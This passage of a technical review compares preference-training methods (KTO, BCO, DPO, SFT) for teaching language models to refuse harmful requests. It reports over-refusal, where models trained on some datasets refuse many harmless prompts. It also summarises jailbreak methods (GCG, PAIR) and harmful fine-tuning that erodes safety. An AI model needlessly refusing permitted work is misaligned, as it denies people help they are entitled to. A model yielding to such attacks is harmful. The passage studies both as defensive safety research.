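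When a quarter of the data came from shared prompts, KTO's win rate on FLAN prompts fell below the starting model's. BCO's win rate also fell below it without distribution matching, a correction that reweights bad examples by how common their prompts are among the good ones. With the correction, BCO's win rate stayed above the starting model's.

At that setting, seven out of eight FLAN examples had a bad label and seven out of eight ShareGPT examples had a good one, so the task alone predicted the label 87.5% of the time. For a new trick that has always worked, the prompt predicts the label every time. That mismatch is more extreme than the one that pushed KTO below its starting point.

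A lower score on FLAN tasks means the model has been damaged, but a less useful answer to a request for weapons may be what the developer wants. There, the damage would show up on harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones, which Jung and colleagues didn't test. Their experiment makes it plausible that one-sided labels cause over-refusal, but it didn't measure over-refusal.

In a second experiment, the mismatch between the classes was already present in the data. UltraFeedback contains answers from several models, each with a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Jung and colleagues made a separate dataset from the answers of each of three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-2-70b-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, counting a score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. GPT-3.5 Turbo got a fairly even mix of the two on conversational prompts but few thumbs-up on FLAN and question-answering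 prompts, so the two classes had different mixes of prompts.

Jung and colleagues trained two models, StableLM and Mistral-7B, on each dataset. BCO with matching improved both models on every dataset and beat BCO without matching in all six cases. KTO failed to align StableLM on the two Llama datasets. Jung and colleagues suggest that KTO may need a stronger starting model when the prompts are mismatched. Mistral-7B's better results would fit that explanation, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

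The gains were small in absolute terms. On the GPT-3.5 Turbo data, StableLM trained with plain cross-entropy won 12.18% of comparisons. Adding the shift δ raised this to 13.75%, adding matching instead raised it to 14.84%, and adding both raised it to 16.16%. The published version of Jung and colleagues' paper extends the tests to four starting models. These results show that mismatched prompts can hurt a model trained on binary labels, even with KTO. They are weaker evidence for this particular correction, which has the drawback, described earlier, of discounting the unsafe examples in safety data.

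### Whether to discard common examples

Byrd and Lipton suggested deliberately discarding part of the larger class when weights fail to correct an imbalance. Two studies from 2026 tested this idea on detectors, which flag bad text instead of writing responses. One advantage these studies have over the alignment experiments is that they measured performance on the rare class itself.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. With 1 to 10 examples of the rare class, probes trained on a large number of common examples as well did better than probes trained on equal numbers of each class. On a set of spam emails, the extra common examples raised the five best probes' AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) by an average of 0.045 and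 their recall (the share of positive examples caught) by 0.093. With 50 to 150 rare examples, the AUC gain vanished and the recall gain shrank to 0.015.

The probes had not seen spam text messages in training. On these messages, the extra common examples lowered recall by 0.031 with 1 to 10 rare examples and by 0.059 with 50 to 150. This drop on unfamiliar data is the more worrying result for safety, because new failures will often look different from the known ones.

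*TWGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Taiwanese users, trained on data that kept the natural share of unsafe content, 7.2%. Compared with a version trained on balanced data, it raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more unsafe content. Its overall score was slightly better, but that score treats the two errors as comparable. A developer who worries much more about missing unsafe content than about false alarms might prefer the balanced version.

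Neither result transfers directly to a model that writes responses, but they give little reason to discard safe examples when there are fewer than ten unsafe ones. Jindal and colleagues also found that more data of either class helped. With a hundred unsafe examples, the case for keeping everything is weaker and depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. In either case, safe responses to harmful prompts should be the last examples removed, because raising their probability leaves less for the unsafe responses.

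### What a win rate can hide

Nearly all the alignment results above are win rates, which measure rare failures poorly. Suppose 1% of the test prompts are harmful, and removing the unsafe examples from training turns a model that always refuses these prompts into one that always complies. Even if the judge counts every one of these answers as a loss, the win rate can fall by at most one percentage point. The OpenAssistant intervals extend 3.6 or 3.7 points on each side, which implies about 480 test prompts. Only about five of those would be harmful, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from noise.

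The judge may not mark down unsafe answers. For the datasets made from UltraFeedback, Jung and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, and a judge with that instruction could well prefer a full answer to a harmful request over a refusal, which would give a less safe model a higher score. In KTO's tests, GPT-4's instructions did include harmlessness, but as one of three qualities in a single verdict. The mathematics and reasoning tests don't measure refusals.

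Automatic judges are also more reliable on averages than on single answers. Jindal and colleagues had two OpenAI models judge the same comparisons on kto-mix-14k. The overall win rates were close, at 65.9% and 63.8%, but the models agreed only moderately on individual verdicts, with a Cohen's κ of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Such errors largely cancel over 1,500 comparisons, but not over the handful that involve a dangerous request.

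No published experiment appears to have measured harmful compliance while removing unsafe examples step by step. The claim that binary labels tolerate imbalance in safety training is therefore based on an analogy with general quality. PRO's first row makes this analogy plausible because it covers the relevant class and ratio, but the outcome measured was a win rate rather than harmful compliance.

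The missing experiment would not be hard to run. BeaverTails has safety labels on a large number of responses, and a researcher could cut the unsafe ones to 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the data while keeping every prompt that still has a safe response. A second series would also remove the harmful prompts, to separate the effect of having few unsafe labels from the effect of having few harmful requests. KTO and BCO would train on the remaining labels, and DPO would train on the remaining pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. Giving DPO the full dataset, as in the Llama-7B test, would hide how much scarcity hurts training on pairs.

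The test set would have to be larger than usual. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 2% to 4% at the 5% significance level, each model must be tested on about 1,140 harmful prompts. Detecting over-refusal would also require a separate set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

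## Comparisons of the two approaches on harmful prompts

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from studies that trained models on harmful prompts and then counted refusals. DPO badly damaged the model in some of these studies and made it safer in others. Most of the difference seems to come from the training data.

### DPO and KTO on Singlish

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, tried to make a chatbot less toxic in Singlish, the English creole of Singapore. They started from SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3-8B for Southeast Asian languages, which had no explicit safety training.

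The prompts came from posts on a local forum and on Reddit, some toxic and some harmless. The researchers put each post into a template, such as a request to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. Each harmful prompt had two responses, a refusal written by GPT-4o (labelled safe) and SEA-Lion's reply (labelled unsafe). Each harmless prompt had only SEA-Lion's reply, labelled safe. DPO needs two responses to a prompt, so it could use only the harmful half of the 25,000 samples, while KTO could use all of them.

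The test set had 12,500 new harmful prompts and 12,500 new harmless ones. One classifier checked the responses for toxic Singlish, and another checked them for refusals.

| Training | Toxic responses to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
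| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

After SFT, DPO led the model to refuse 24.0% of harmless prompts, while KTO left the figure at 1.0%. KTO's advantage came from the harmless examples in its training data, not from its loss. When Lim and colleagues restricted KTO to the harmful prompts that DPO had used, the model refused 30.6% of harmless prompts.

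When the training data contains only harmful prompts, every good example is a refusal, so a model can lower either loss by refusing everything. SFT had already taught this model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but further training on only harmful prompts weakened that ability.

KTO's reference point z is supposed to discourage a general drift towards refusal, but here it evidently did not. This may be because training treats z as a constant when computing gradients. If the model refuses more often on all prompts, z rises along with the reward of each refusal, and the difference between them stays near zero, where KTO's gradient is largest. The push towards refusing therefore continues at full strength.

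Binary labels still have a practical advantage in this setting because the harmless examples didn't need to be paired with a worse response. But any needless refusal can serve as the worse response to a harmless prompt, and a program can easily generate 12,500 of them. Training on these pairs would have discouraged the DPO model from refusing harmless prompts. Lim and colleagues did not try this, so their study doesn't show how DPO compares with KTO when both are trained on the same harmful and harmless prompts.

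SFT raised refusals of harmful prompts by 89.2 percentage points, and KTO added another 1.1, or about 140 more refusals across 12,500 prompts. Needless refusals fell from about 150 to 125. SFT used only good responses, so nearly all of the improvement in refusing harmful prompts required no unsafe examples, either as binary labels or as preference pairs.

The toxicity column is a poor measure of harmful compliance. After SFT and KTO, the model failed to refuse only 0.4% of harmful prompts, but the classifier marked 8.7% of its responses as toxic, so at least 8.3% of the responses were refusals marked as toxic. These refusals may have quoted offensive words, since GPT-4o had a list of such words when it wrote the example refusals. The abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but toxicity fell by 83%. The share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse fell by more than 99%, which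 fits the claim much better.

Two features of the data also limit the study's conclusions. First, SEA-Lion's replies to harmful prompts all seem to have been labelled unsafe, although the classifier found only half of such replies toxic in the test. Second, the researchers wrote 21 templates but did not use ten of them with harmless posts, because SEA-Lion too often replied harmfully to those ten regardless of the post's content. A model could therefore learn to refuse any prompt that uses one of those ten templates. If all the templates were equally common, those ten would account for nearly half of the harmful prompts.

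Unsafe examples were also common in the Singlish data. Half of the prompts were harmful, and if each harmful prompt contributed both of its responses, a third of KTO's labels were unsafe. In a log where only 1% of labels are unsafe, DPO would have far fewer pairs and KTO would need a large class weight. The Singlish results don't show which loss would degrade more under those conditions.

### An attempt to stabilise KTO

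Without SFT, KTO training on the Singlish data was unstable. The estimated divergence from the reference model jumped suddenly, and the rewards on unsafe examples declined. Lim and colleagues suspected that the cause was KTO's reference point, z, which is set to the estimated divergence. They compared two good responses that both have a reward of 10, one with z at 5 and the other with z at 10. KTO's gradient factor is 0.007 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the response with the larger divergence gets an update 38 times as strong, which they considered backwards.

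Their variant, KTO-S, changes the sign of z according to the sign of the reward. With S equal to 1 for a positive reward and −1 for a negative one, the losses become

desirable response: λ_D · (1 − σ(r + S·z))

undesirable response: λ_U · (1 − σ(−S·z − r))

KTO-S has the same losses as KTO for negative rewards. For positive rewards, it replaces r − z with r + z, which always makes the gradient smaller. That is sensible for a good response that training has already made more likely. But it worsens a weakness of KTO, which already has a small gradient for an unsafe response that training has made much more likely by mistake. For example, if an unsafe response has a reward of 3 and z is 1, the gradient factor is 0.105 in KTO and 0.018 in KTO-S.

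Training curves were smoother with KTO-S than with ordinary KTO, but the model was no better. When training followed SFT, the model refused 99.5% of harmful prompts with KTO-S and 99.6% with ordinary KTO. Needless refusals rose from 1.0% with ordinary KTO to 4.1% with KTO-S. Starting with SFT also removed the jump in divergence, and it is a better remedy than KTO-S.

### Pairs of two refusals

Every Singlish pair consists of a refusal and SEA-Lion's original reply. If a developer's model already refuses most harmful requests, pairs sampled from it will be very different, and training on them can make the model unsafe.

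*Unintentional Unalignment* tested this with 435 harmful prompts. The researchers sampled two responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, and a judge model marked each one as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one. The researchers then ran DPO for one epoch on 85% of the prompts (about 370), which is only about 12 steps at 32 pairs per step.

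The only aim of the training was to teach refusal, with no attempt to keep the models helpful. Yet refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT. They fell by similar amounts on the held-out test prompts.

Because the responses were sampled from a mostly safe model, both were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO therefore mostly lowered the likelihood of one refusal relative to another. In this experiment, training on pairs of two safe responses damaged the model, whereas the earlier cost estimates had treated such pairs only as wasted work.

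The underlying effect is called likelihood displacement. The preferred response becomes less likely even as the loss falls, which can happen because DPO tracks only the gap in likelihood between the two responses. The effect is harmless if the lost probability goes to an equally good refusal, but it is called catastrophic if the probability goes to a response with the opposite meaning.

Preference training on a single prompt with one-word answers is enough to cause catastrophic likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer loses probability to answers with the opposite meaning. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, and in some runs "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

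The explanation lies in how a model chooses its next word. It holds a vector for every word, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A DPO step raises the log-probability of each other word according to how well its vector lines up with the difference

W(preferred) − W(rejected)

Subtraction removes whatever the two words have in common. "Sure" and "Yes" both express agreement, so little of that meaning remains in the difference, and what does remain may point towards unrelated or opposite words. Two refusals of the same request also share most of their meaning.

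### Finding the harmful pairs before training

For longer responses, the overlap also depends on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while reading a text. Let s₊ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and s₋ the sum over the rejected one. *Unintentional Unalignment* defines the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = s₊·s₋ − s₊·s₊

A higher score predicts a larger drop in the probability of the preferred response. The score's formula matches the earlier expression for the effect of one DPO step, except that it uses hidden states instead of gradients and has the opposite sign. It takes much less compute because it needs only one pass through the dataset.

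In a two-dimensional example, let s₊ be (3, 1). If s₋ is (3, −1), the responses are similar and the score is 8 − 10 = −2. If s₋ is (−1, 3), the vectors are orthogonal and the score is −10. A rejected response twice as long might double the first s₋ to (6, −2), which would raise the score to 6. Because length affects the score so strongly, the researchers filtered the safety data with a length-normalised version.

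They checked the score on general preference data by training models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of only their final hidden states, did not predict this drop.

On the harmful prompts, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered refusals about as much as training on the full set.

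The researchers then tried three remedies:

| Change to the training | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | Rose, by more than with an added SFT term |
| Add an SFT term for the preferred response to the loss | Did not drop |
| Use human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, written by various models | Did not drop |

The SFT term directly penalizes any drop in the probability of the preferred response. But it leaves the bad pairs in the data, where they keep training the model to make one refusal less likely than another. Filtering removes these pairs, but keeping 5% of the 370 leaves only about 18, fewer than one training step uses. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, and refusals dropped again when more pairs were kept.

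Training on about 18 well-chosen pairs helped more than training on 370 unfiltered pairs with a corrected loss. A developer may not need the score to find such pairs. The judge had already marked every response as a refusal or not, so keeping only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal would remove most of the high-scoring pairs. The human-labelled pairs all had this form, and training on them made the preferred responses more likely. The experiment measured only refusals of harmful prompts, so the effect of these remedies on over-refusal is unknown.

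### Whether binary labels avoid the problem

Binary labels would mark both refusals as safe, which should prevent the failure with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Unintentional Unalignment* lists KTO among the methods still to be tested for likelihood displacement. The Singlish study can't settle whether binary labels would prevent the failure, because none of its pairs consisted of two ordinary refusals from the same model.

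Binary labels may bring the effect back through the class weight. Consider one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe response, and write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of their log-probabilities, as before. In DPO, a small step changes the safe response in proportion to g₊·g₊ − g₊·g₋. In KTO, at the start of training, the change is proportional to

λ_D · g₊·g₊ − λ_U · g₊·g₋

With equal weights, this expression is the same as in DPO. With a weight of 99 on the unsafe response, an overlap g₊·g₋ of just over 1% of g₊·g₊ is enough to make the safe response less likely. If the data contain no safe response to the prompt, the first term is zero and any positive overlap makes the safe response less likely.

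This calculation ignores the other examples, some of which will make refusals more likely. But small positive overlaps are probably common. For Llama-3-8B on general preference data, more than 99% of the products between the hidden states of different responses were positive. Once a safe response had fallen well below the threshold, BCO would push harder than KTO to restore it.

Binary labels remove the worst case, in which training treats a good refusal as something to avoid. But a heavy penalty on unsafe responses could still make good refusals less likely. A small experiment could check this by running KTO at several class weights and tracking the log-probability of safe responses.

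### A model that almost never refused

DPO can also fail without displacement. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to teach refusal to a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, none of which changed its compliance with harmful requests.

The first attempt used harmful text from an existing collection, and the third used about 28,400 pairs from other developers together with a second preference dataset. The published account gives few details of either. The second attempt, which is more informative, used pairs that contrasted a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had actually given. An initial run of 24 steps had no effect, so the researchers doubled the learning rate and trained for 153 steps. The model then ranked almost every training pair correctly, but it still refused none of 16 new harmful prompts and apparently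 none of four prompts from its training data.

The reported rewards show how a model can get a perfect training score and still almost never refuse. With β = 0.1, the refusals ended with an average reward of 0.85, and the gap to the harmful answers was 1.03. This means a typical refusal had become about 4,900 times as likely as before, and the harmful answer about a sixth as likely. If the refusal started with a probability of one in a billion, it ended at about one in 200,000, still too rare to notice in a conversation.

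Menezes and colleagues draw a similar lesson. Training compares two complete texts given to the model, but in use the model has to choose the first word of a refusal itself. They advise against trusting the training figures until the model has written its own responses to test prompts. This advice also suits KTO and BCO, which use the same reward.

The study is weaker evidence against DPO in general. The second attempt used a fifth of the learning rate that greatly changed Llama's refusals in about 12 steps. The comparison is loose because the Llama model was larger and already refused three quarters of the prompts, but a stronger run might have given a different result.

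SFT worked. The researchers trained the model to imitate 1,539 refusals generated from 465 harmful prompts, and mixed in 280 helpful answers to harmless or sensitive requests and 1,700 general instruction examples. Without this training, the model refused about 1–3% of harmful prompts. With it, the model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful prompts, and also 9.2% of 184 prompts that it should have answered.

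Those figures come from an automatic check for typical refusal phrases. A manual review of the six responses that failed the check found four refusals with unusual wording and one harmful answer. The published account gives a true failure rate of one in 218 but does not explain the sixth response.

Harmless data mattered as much here as it did for Singlish. In an early version, general instructions made up only 10.6% of the mix, and the model declined half of the 34 prompts in an over-refusal test. Menezes and colleagues then varied only that share. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general instructions to 5.9% with 50%. It rose to 11.8% with 60%, but on 34 prompts that is a difference of two responses. The model refused all 16 harmful prompts until general instructions reached 40% of the mix, after which it failed to refuse one or two.

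The study did not test binary labels, so it doesn't show whether KTO would have done better. When a model almost never refuses, SFT has an obvious advantage over training on either binary labels or preference pairs. SFT keeps raising the probability of the refusal until the model is likely to write it, whereas DPO's training signal fades once the gap between the two responses is wide enough.

### KTO and BCO on unsafe images

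The only side-by-side account of losses for binary labels on safety data comes from image generation. In *GuardPaint*, Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) built a system that monitors an image generator as it runs. When the system detects nudity or violence, a second model repaints that part of the picture, for instance by adding clothes. They trained the repainting model on about 2,000 examples of safe replacements, and then on images that an automatic classifier had labeled safe or unsafe. They considered DPO too expensive because it would have required a better and a worse version of each image.

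They chose KTO first because its asymmetric treatment of gains and losses seemed to suit a task in which a missed unsafe image is much worse than a needless repair. KTO worked badly in several runs. In one, the model filled the marked area with plain blue patches, which lowered the loss but ruined the picture. In others, it smeared the area, or its scores for safe and unsafe images stayed at about 0.5 for the first 500 steps.

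Dhoot and colleagues then switched to BCO and eventually got a model that added clothing. They give two reasons for the switch that are also relevant to text. First, their version of KTO took its threshold from the safe examples alone, while BCO uses the midpoint between the safe and unsafe classes. Second, KTO's gradient shrinks on the worst failures even with class weights. They reverse the limits of BCO's gradient, describing it as largest on examples that the model already gets right. By their own formula, it is largest on the examples the model gets most wrong, which is a better argument for BCO.

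But this was not a controlled comparison, because the researchers changed more than the loss. They also raised β from 7 to 50 and added or reworked several penalties that keep the rest of the picture intact. Early BCO runs smeared the image too, until the researchers added a steep penalty on large changes. Their version of KTO also lacked the usual estimate of z from mismatched examples. The work shows that BCO can succeed on a safety task with binary labels, but it is only weak evidence that KTO can't.

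Safe images had a class weight of 1, nudity 5 and violence 12, and each batch contained eight safe images and four of each unsafe kind, so the unsafe images carried 89% of the weight. In the running example, an unsafe weight of about 840 would give the same balance, which is far above the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. This weighting was workable for the images because other terms in the loss protected the safe ones. A developer who wants to weight unsafe text this heavily probably needs similar protection, such as an SFT term on good answers to harmless prompts.

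Starting with SFT was again important. When Dhoot and colleagues ran BCO on a model that had not gone through SFT, its images collapsed into smears and it never recovered. The model could learn what to avoid from the unsafe labels, but it needed examples to learn what to generate instead.

### Where DPO made models safer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half on harmless prompts and half on harmful ones. For every harmful prompt, the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe. This dataset avoids both problems described above, because no pair consists of two refusals and half of the pairs concern ordinary questions.

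They also proposed a repair to the loss, called B-DPO. It starts from a measure of how closely a model associates a response with its prompt. The measure, mutual information, is the model's average uncertainty about the next word without the prompt, minus its average uncertainty with the prompt. On harmful prompts, the models tended to associate the safe response more closely. Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO then overfits the familiar response instead of learning the preference. B-DPO multiplies the two rewards in the DPO loss by

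λ₊ = 2 · I₋^α / (I₊^α + I₋^α) for the better response

λ₋ = 2 · I₊^α / (I₊^α + I₋^α) for the worse response

I₊ and I₋ are the mutual information of the better and worse responses, and α is 1.5. If I₊ is twice I₋, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48, so the loss pushes the unsafe response down nearly three times as hard as it pushes the safe one up. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each step the same as in DPO.

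The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely. To get past the model's defences, GCG adds a string of odd characters to the request, and PAIR uses another language model to reword the request repeatedly.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | XSTest, harmful half | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None | 80.5 | 82.5 | 97.4 | 58 |
| | DPO | 84.0 | 81.5 | 93.5 | 76 |
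| | B-DPO | 92.0 | 84.5 | 98.6 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 47.1 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 32 |
| | DPO | 70.3 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 72 |
| | B-DPO | 73.5 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 80 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 67.5 | 80.5 | 75.4 | 44 |
| | DPO | 78.9 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 56 |
| | B-DPO | 85.6 | 87.5 | 90.9 | 58 |

Plain DPO made all three models safer on StrongReject and against PAIR, which is the best evidence against the claim that DPO is unsuited to safety training. With pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, it raised Mistral's StrongReject score by 23 points. However, two of the models became more vulnerable to GCG, and Qwen2 lost a point on XSTest.

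B-DPO did even better on all of these tests, but some margins are small. The PAIR test had only 50 requests, and B-DPO's advantage over DPO was two requests on Qwen2 and one on Vicuna. Its 8-point gain for Qwen2 on StrongReject is more convincing. The method's weights alone added 1.3 points and its scaling factor alone added 2.6, so neither accounts for the full gain.

It is less clear that the theory behind B-DPO is right. Its main support comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues split the pairs by the size of the gap in mutual information and ran DPO on each half. As with the Portuguese model, better training figures did not mean better behaviour: pairs with large gaps produced higher training margins but slightly less safe models, by 1.3 points on StrongReject for Mistral. But the two halves may differ in other ways, such as the length or topic of the responses. B-DPO also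 pushes harder against the unsafe response than towards the safe one, which in principle makes likelihood displacement easier. With weights of 0.52 and 1.48, an overlap of about 35% of g₊·g₊ would be enough to lower the likelihood of the safe response.

The comparison included several variants of DPO but not KTO. It also left out the harmless half of XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, so some of B-DPO's safety may come from refusing too readily.

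Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) report a second result in DPO's favour in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to reason about a request before answering or refusing it. The model then gave harmful answers to 14.09% of direct harmful requests, and further training with DPO reduced this to 6.59%. On requests in unusual writing styles, the rate fell from 11.26% to 5.80%.

Their way of building pairs probably helped. As in the experiment that damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they sampled several responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, but they then used a judge model to score every response for harm. For their own method, they kept a pair only if the two scores differed by more than a set threshold, so two good refusals would never form a pair because both would score low.

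Hu and colleagues' method also divides each response into its reasoning and its final answer. In about 15% of the model's failures, one part was sound and the other was not, for instance when the model classified a request as harmful in its reasoning and then complied with it. The method computes a DPO loss for each part and weights it by that part's share of the difference in harm. If the reasoning differs by 1 point and the answer by 3, the answer's loss gets three quarters of the weight. The judge therefore has to score each part of each response separately, and the method converts these pointwise scores into pairs only at the last step.

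## Experiments that train safety from small datasets

B-DPO used 20,000 preference pairs, while the Portuguese model learned to refuse from 1,539 written refusals. Other researchers have succeeded with 700 examples, 100, and in one test ten. The smallest of these numbers come from models that could already refuse before training, so they measure how much data it takes to restore or strengthen refusal, which is less than it takes to teach it. Most of these experiments also train only on safe responses, with no unsafe examples, either labeled or in preference pairs.

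### A few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model with no safety training, on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses from GPT-3.5, mostly refusals. Without the safety examples, 44 of the 50 answers to malicious instructions that they checked by hand were unsafe. Average harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

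The safety training also made the model refuse needlessly. With 2,000 safety examples, it gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as questions about killing weeds. Over-refusal was already severe at 2,000 examples and no run used more, so the study doesn't show that over-refusal grows above that number, although later work cites it as evidence for this. The 2,000 figure probably wouldn't apply to other datasets anyway, because this one contained no harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

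The phrasing of the training prompts also affected safety. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house").

A few hundred examples are not always enough to make a model safer. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral-7B on 800 safe and informative responses, and it stayed about as unsafe as before. Its training mix contained no general instructions, unlike LLaMA-7B's. Their judge also counted a response as safe only if its content was relevant, so some of the failures may have been off-topic answers. When the researchers instead used the same 800 responses to train a router that combined small add-on modules, each already trained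 on unsafe text about one kind of harm, the share of safe responses rose from 17% to 87%.

### Harmless look-alikes and the choice of examples

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIS, a dataset of 2,400 examples. Half are harmful requests and half are harmless requests that look harmful. To make the harmless requests, one model rewrites a prompt until a safety classifier flags it, and a second model checks that the prompt is still harmless.

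They used SFT on two models that had no safety training, a Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca to follow instructions and the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B. For comparison, they trained the same models on much larger datasets and on random samples of those datasets. The table gives averages over six tests with harmful requests and five with harmless ones.

| Training data | Examples | Llama, unsafe | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, unsafe | Qwen, over-refusal |
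|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.3% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

LIS got the best combined score on both models, but that score penalizes unsafe responses and needless refusals equally. Training on all of TRIDENT-Edge, which has only harmful requests, left fewer than half as many unsafe responses as LIS did.

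LIS's advantage, fewer needless refusals, comes from the look-alikes. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400 harmful requests alone, it gave unsafe responses 2.1% of the time and refused 56.5% of harmless requests. With 2,400 look-alikes alone, the figures were 27.4% and 18.1%. Harmless examples had a similar effect in the Singlish study.

Training Llama on a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge worked almost as well against harmful requests as training on all 19,000. Much of a large safety dataset can therefore be redundant, and a developer can save most of the cost by sampling at random.

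Selecting examples carefully may still help. Li and colleagues chose the harmful half of LIS with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many features that each tend to respond to one topic or pattern. They kept the features that were more common in safety data than in general text, then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new features per word. In a test with 1,200 examples from a related dataset, TRIDENT-Core, this method gave an average unsafe rate of 8.9%, compared with 13.1% for random selection.

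It is less clear that covering more features caused the improvement. Choosing prompts to cover as few features as possible gave an unsafe rate of 13.2%, practically the same as choosing at random. Training on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Core lowered the rate to 3.1%, so if the training settings were the same, doubling the data helped more than selecting it.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) cut the data further, from 40,000 safety examples to 700. They used two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 that reason in writing before they answer. At every step, a small classifier used the model's internal state to estimate how likely the model was to refuse. On many harmful requests, this estimate stayed high throughout the reasoning, then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues trained on the 700 examples with the largest drop.

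Before training, 19–38% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 3–6% after training on the 700 examples and to 1–2.5% after training on all 40,000. This is a large improvement for so little data, but two to six times as many attacks succeeded as with the full set. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.0 and 0.7 points with the smaller set, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 points with the full set.

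The main comparison has no random set of 700, so the result doesn't show how much the selection contributed. The researchers also didn't test harmless look-alikes.

### Using a refusal the model already has

Yin and colleagues also made their models safer without any training examples, by switching off a small share of the attention heads (the components that carry information from one part of the text to another). Harmful responses fell below 10%. The models could evidently detect the harmful requests, but something late in the process suppressed the refusal. Seven hundred examples may be enough to repair such a fault, but that is little evidence that they would be enough to teach refusal to a model that has never learned it.

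*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) relies on this existing ability directly. It compares a model's internal states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding this direction to the model's internal state at every token produces a teacher that refuses almost everything, including the question "Who is Larry Page?". The original model, the student, then writes its own responses to 100 harmful prompts. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, but only for 50 tokens typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" and "illegal".

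| Model | Attacks that succeed, before | After SafeSteer | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 3.75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 1.13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 2.74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 2.49% |

SafeSteer's results on the Qwen models are impressive because the best competing methods trained on the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. But SafeSteer barely made a difference on Llama-3-8B. All four models had already gone through safety training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model that can refuse.

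Although the teacher tended to refuse everything, the student showed no more over-refusal than the original model on 805 ordinary instructions. This is an easy test, though, and the effect on harmless requests that sound dangerous is unknown.

### Keeping a model safe during later fine-tuning

Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer who uploads 1,000 examples to a fine-tuning service. Most of the examples taught the model to classify film reviews, but 10% were harmful requests with harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the safety-trained model Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe responses to 51.0% of harmful prompts (its harmful score).

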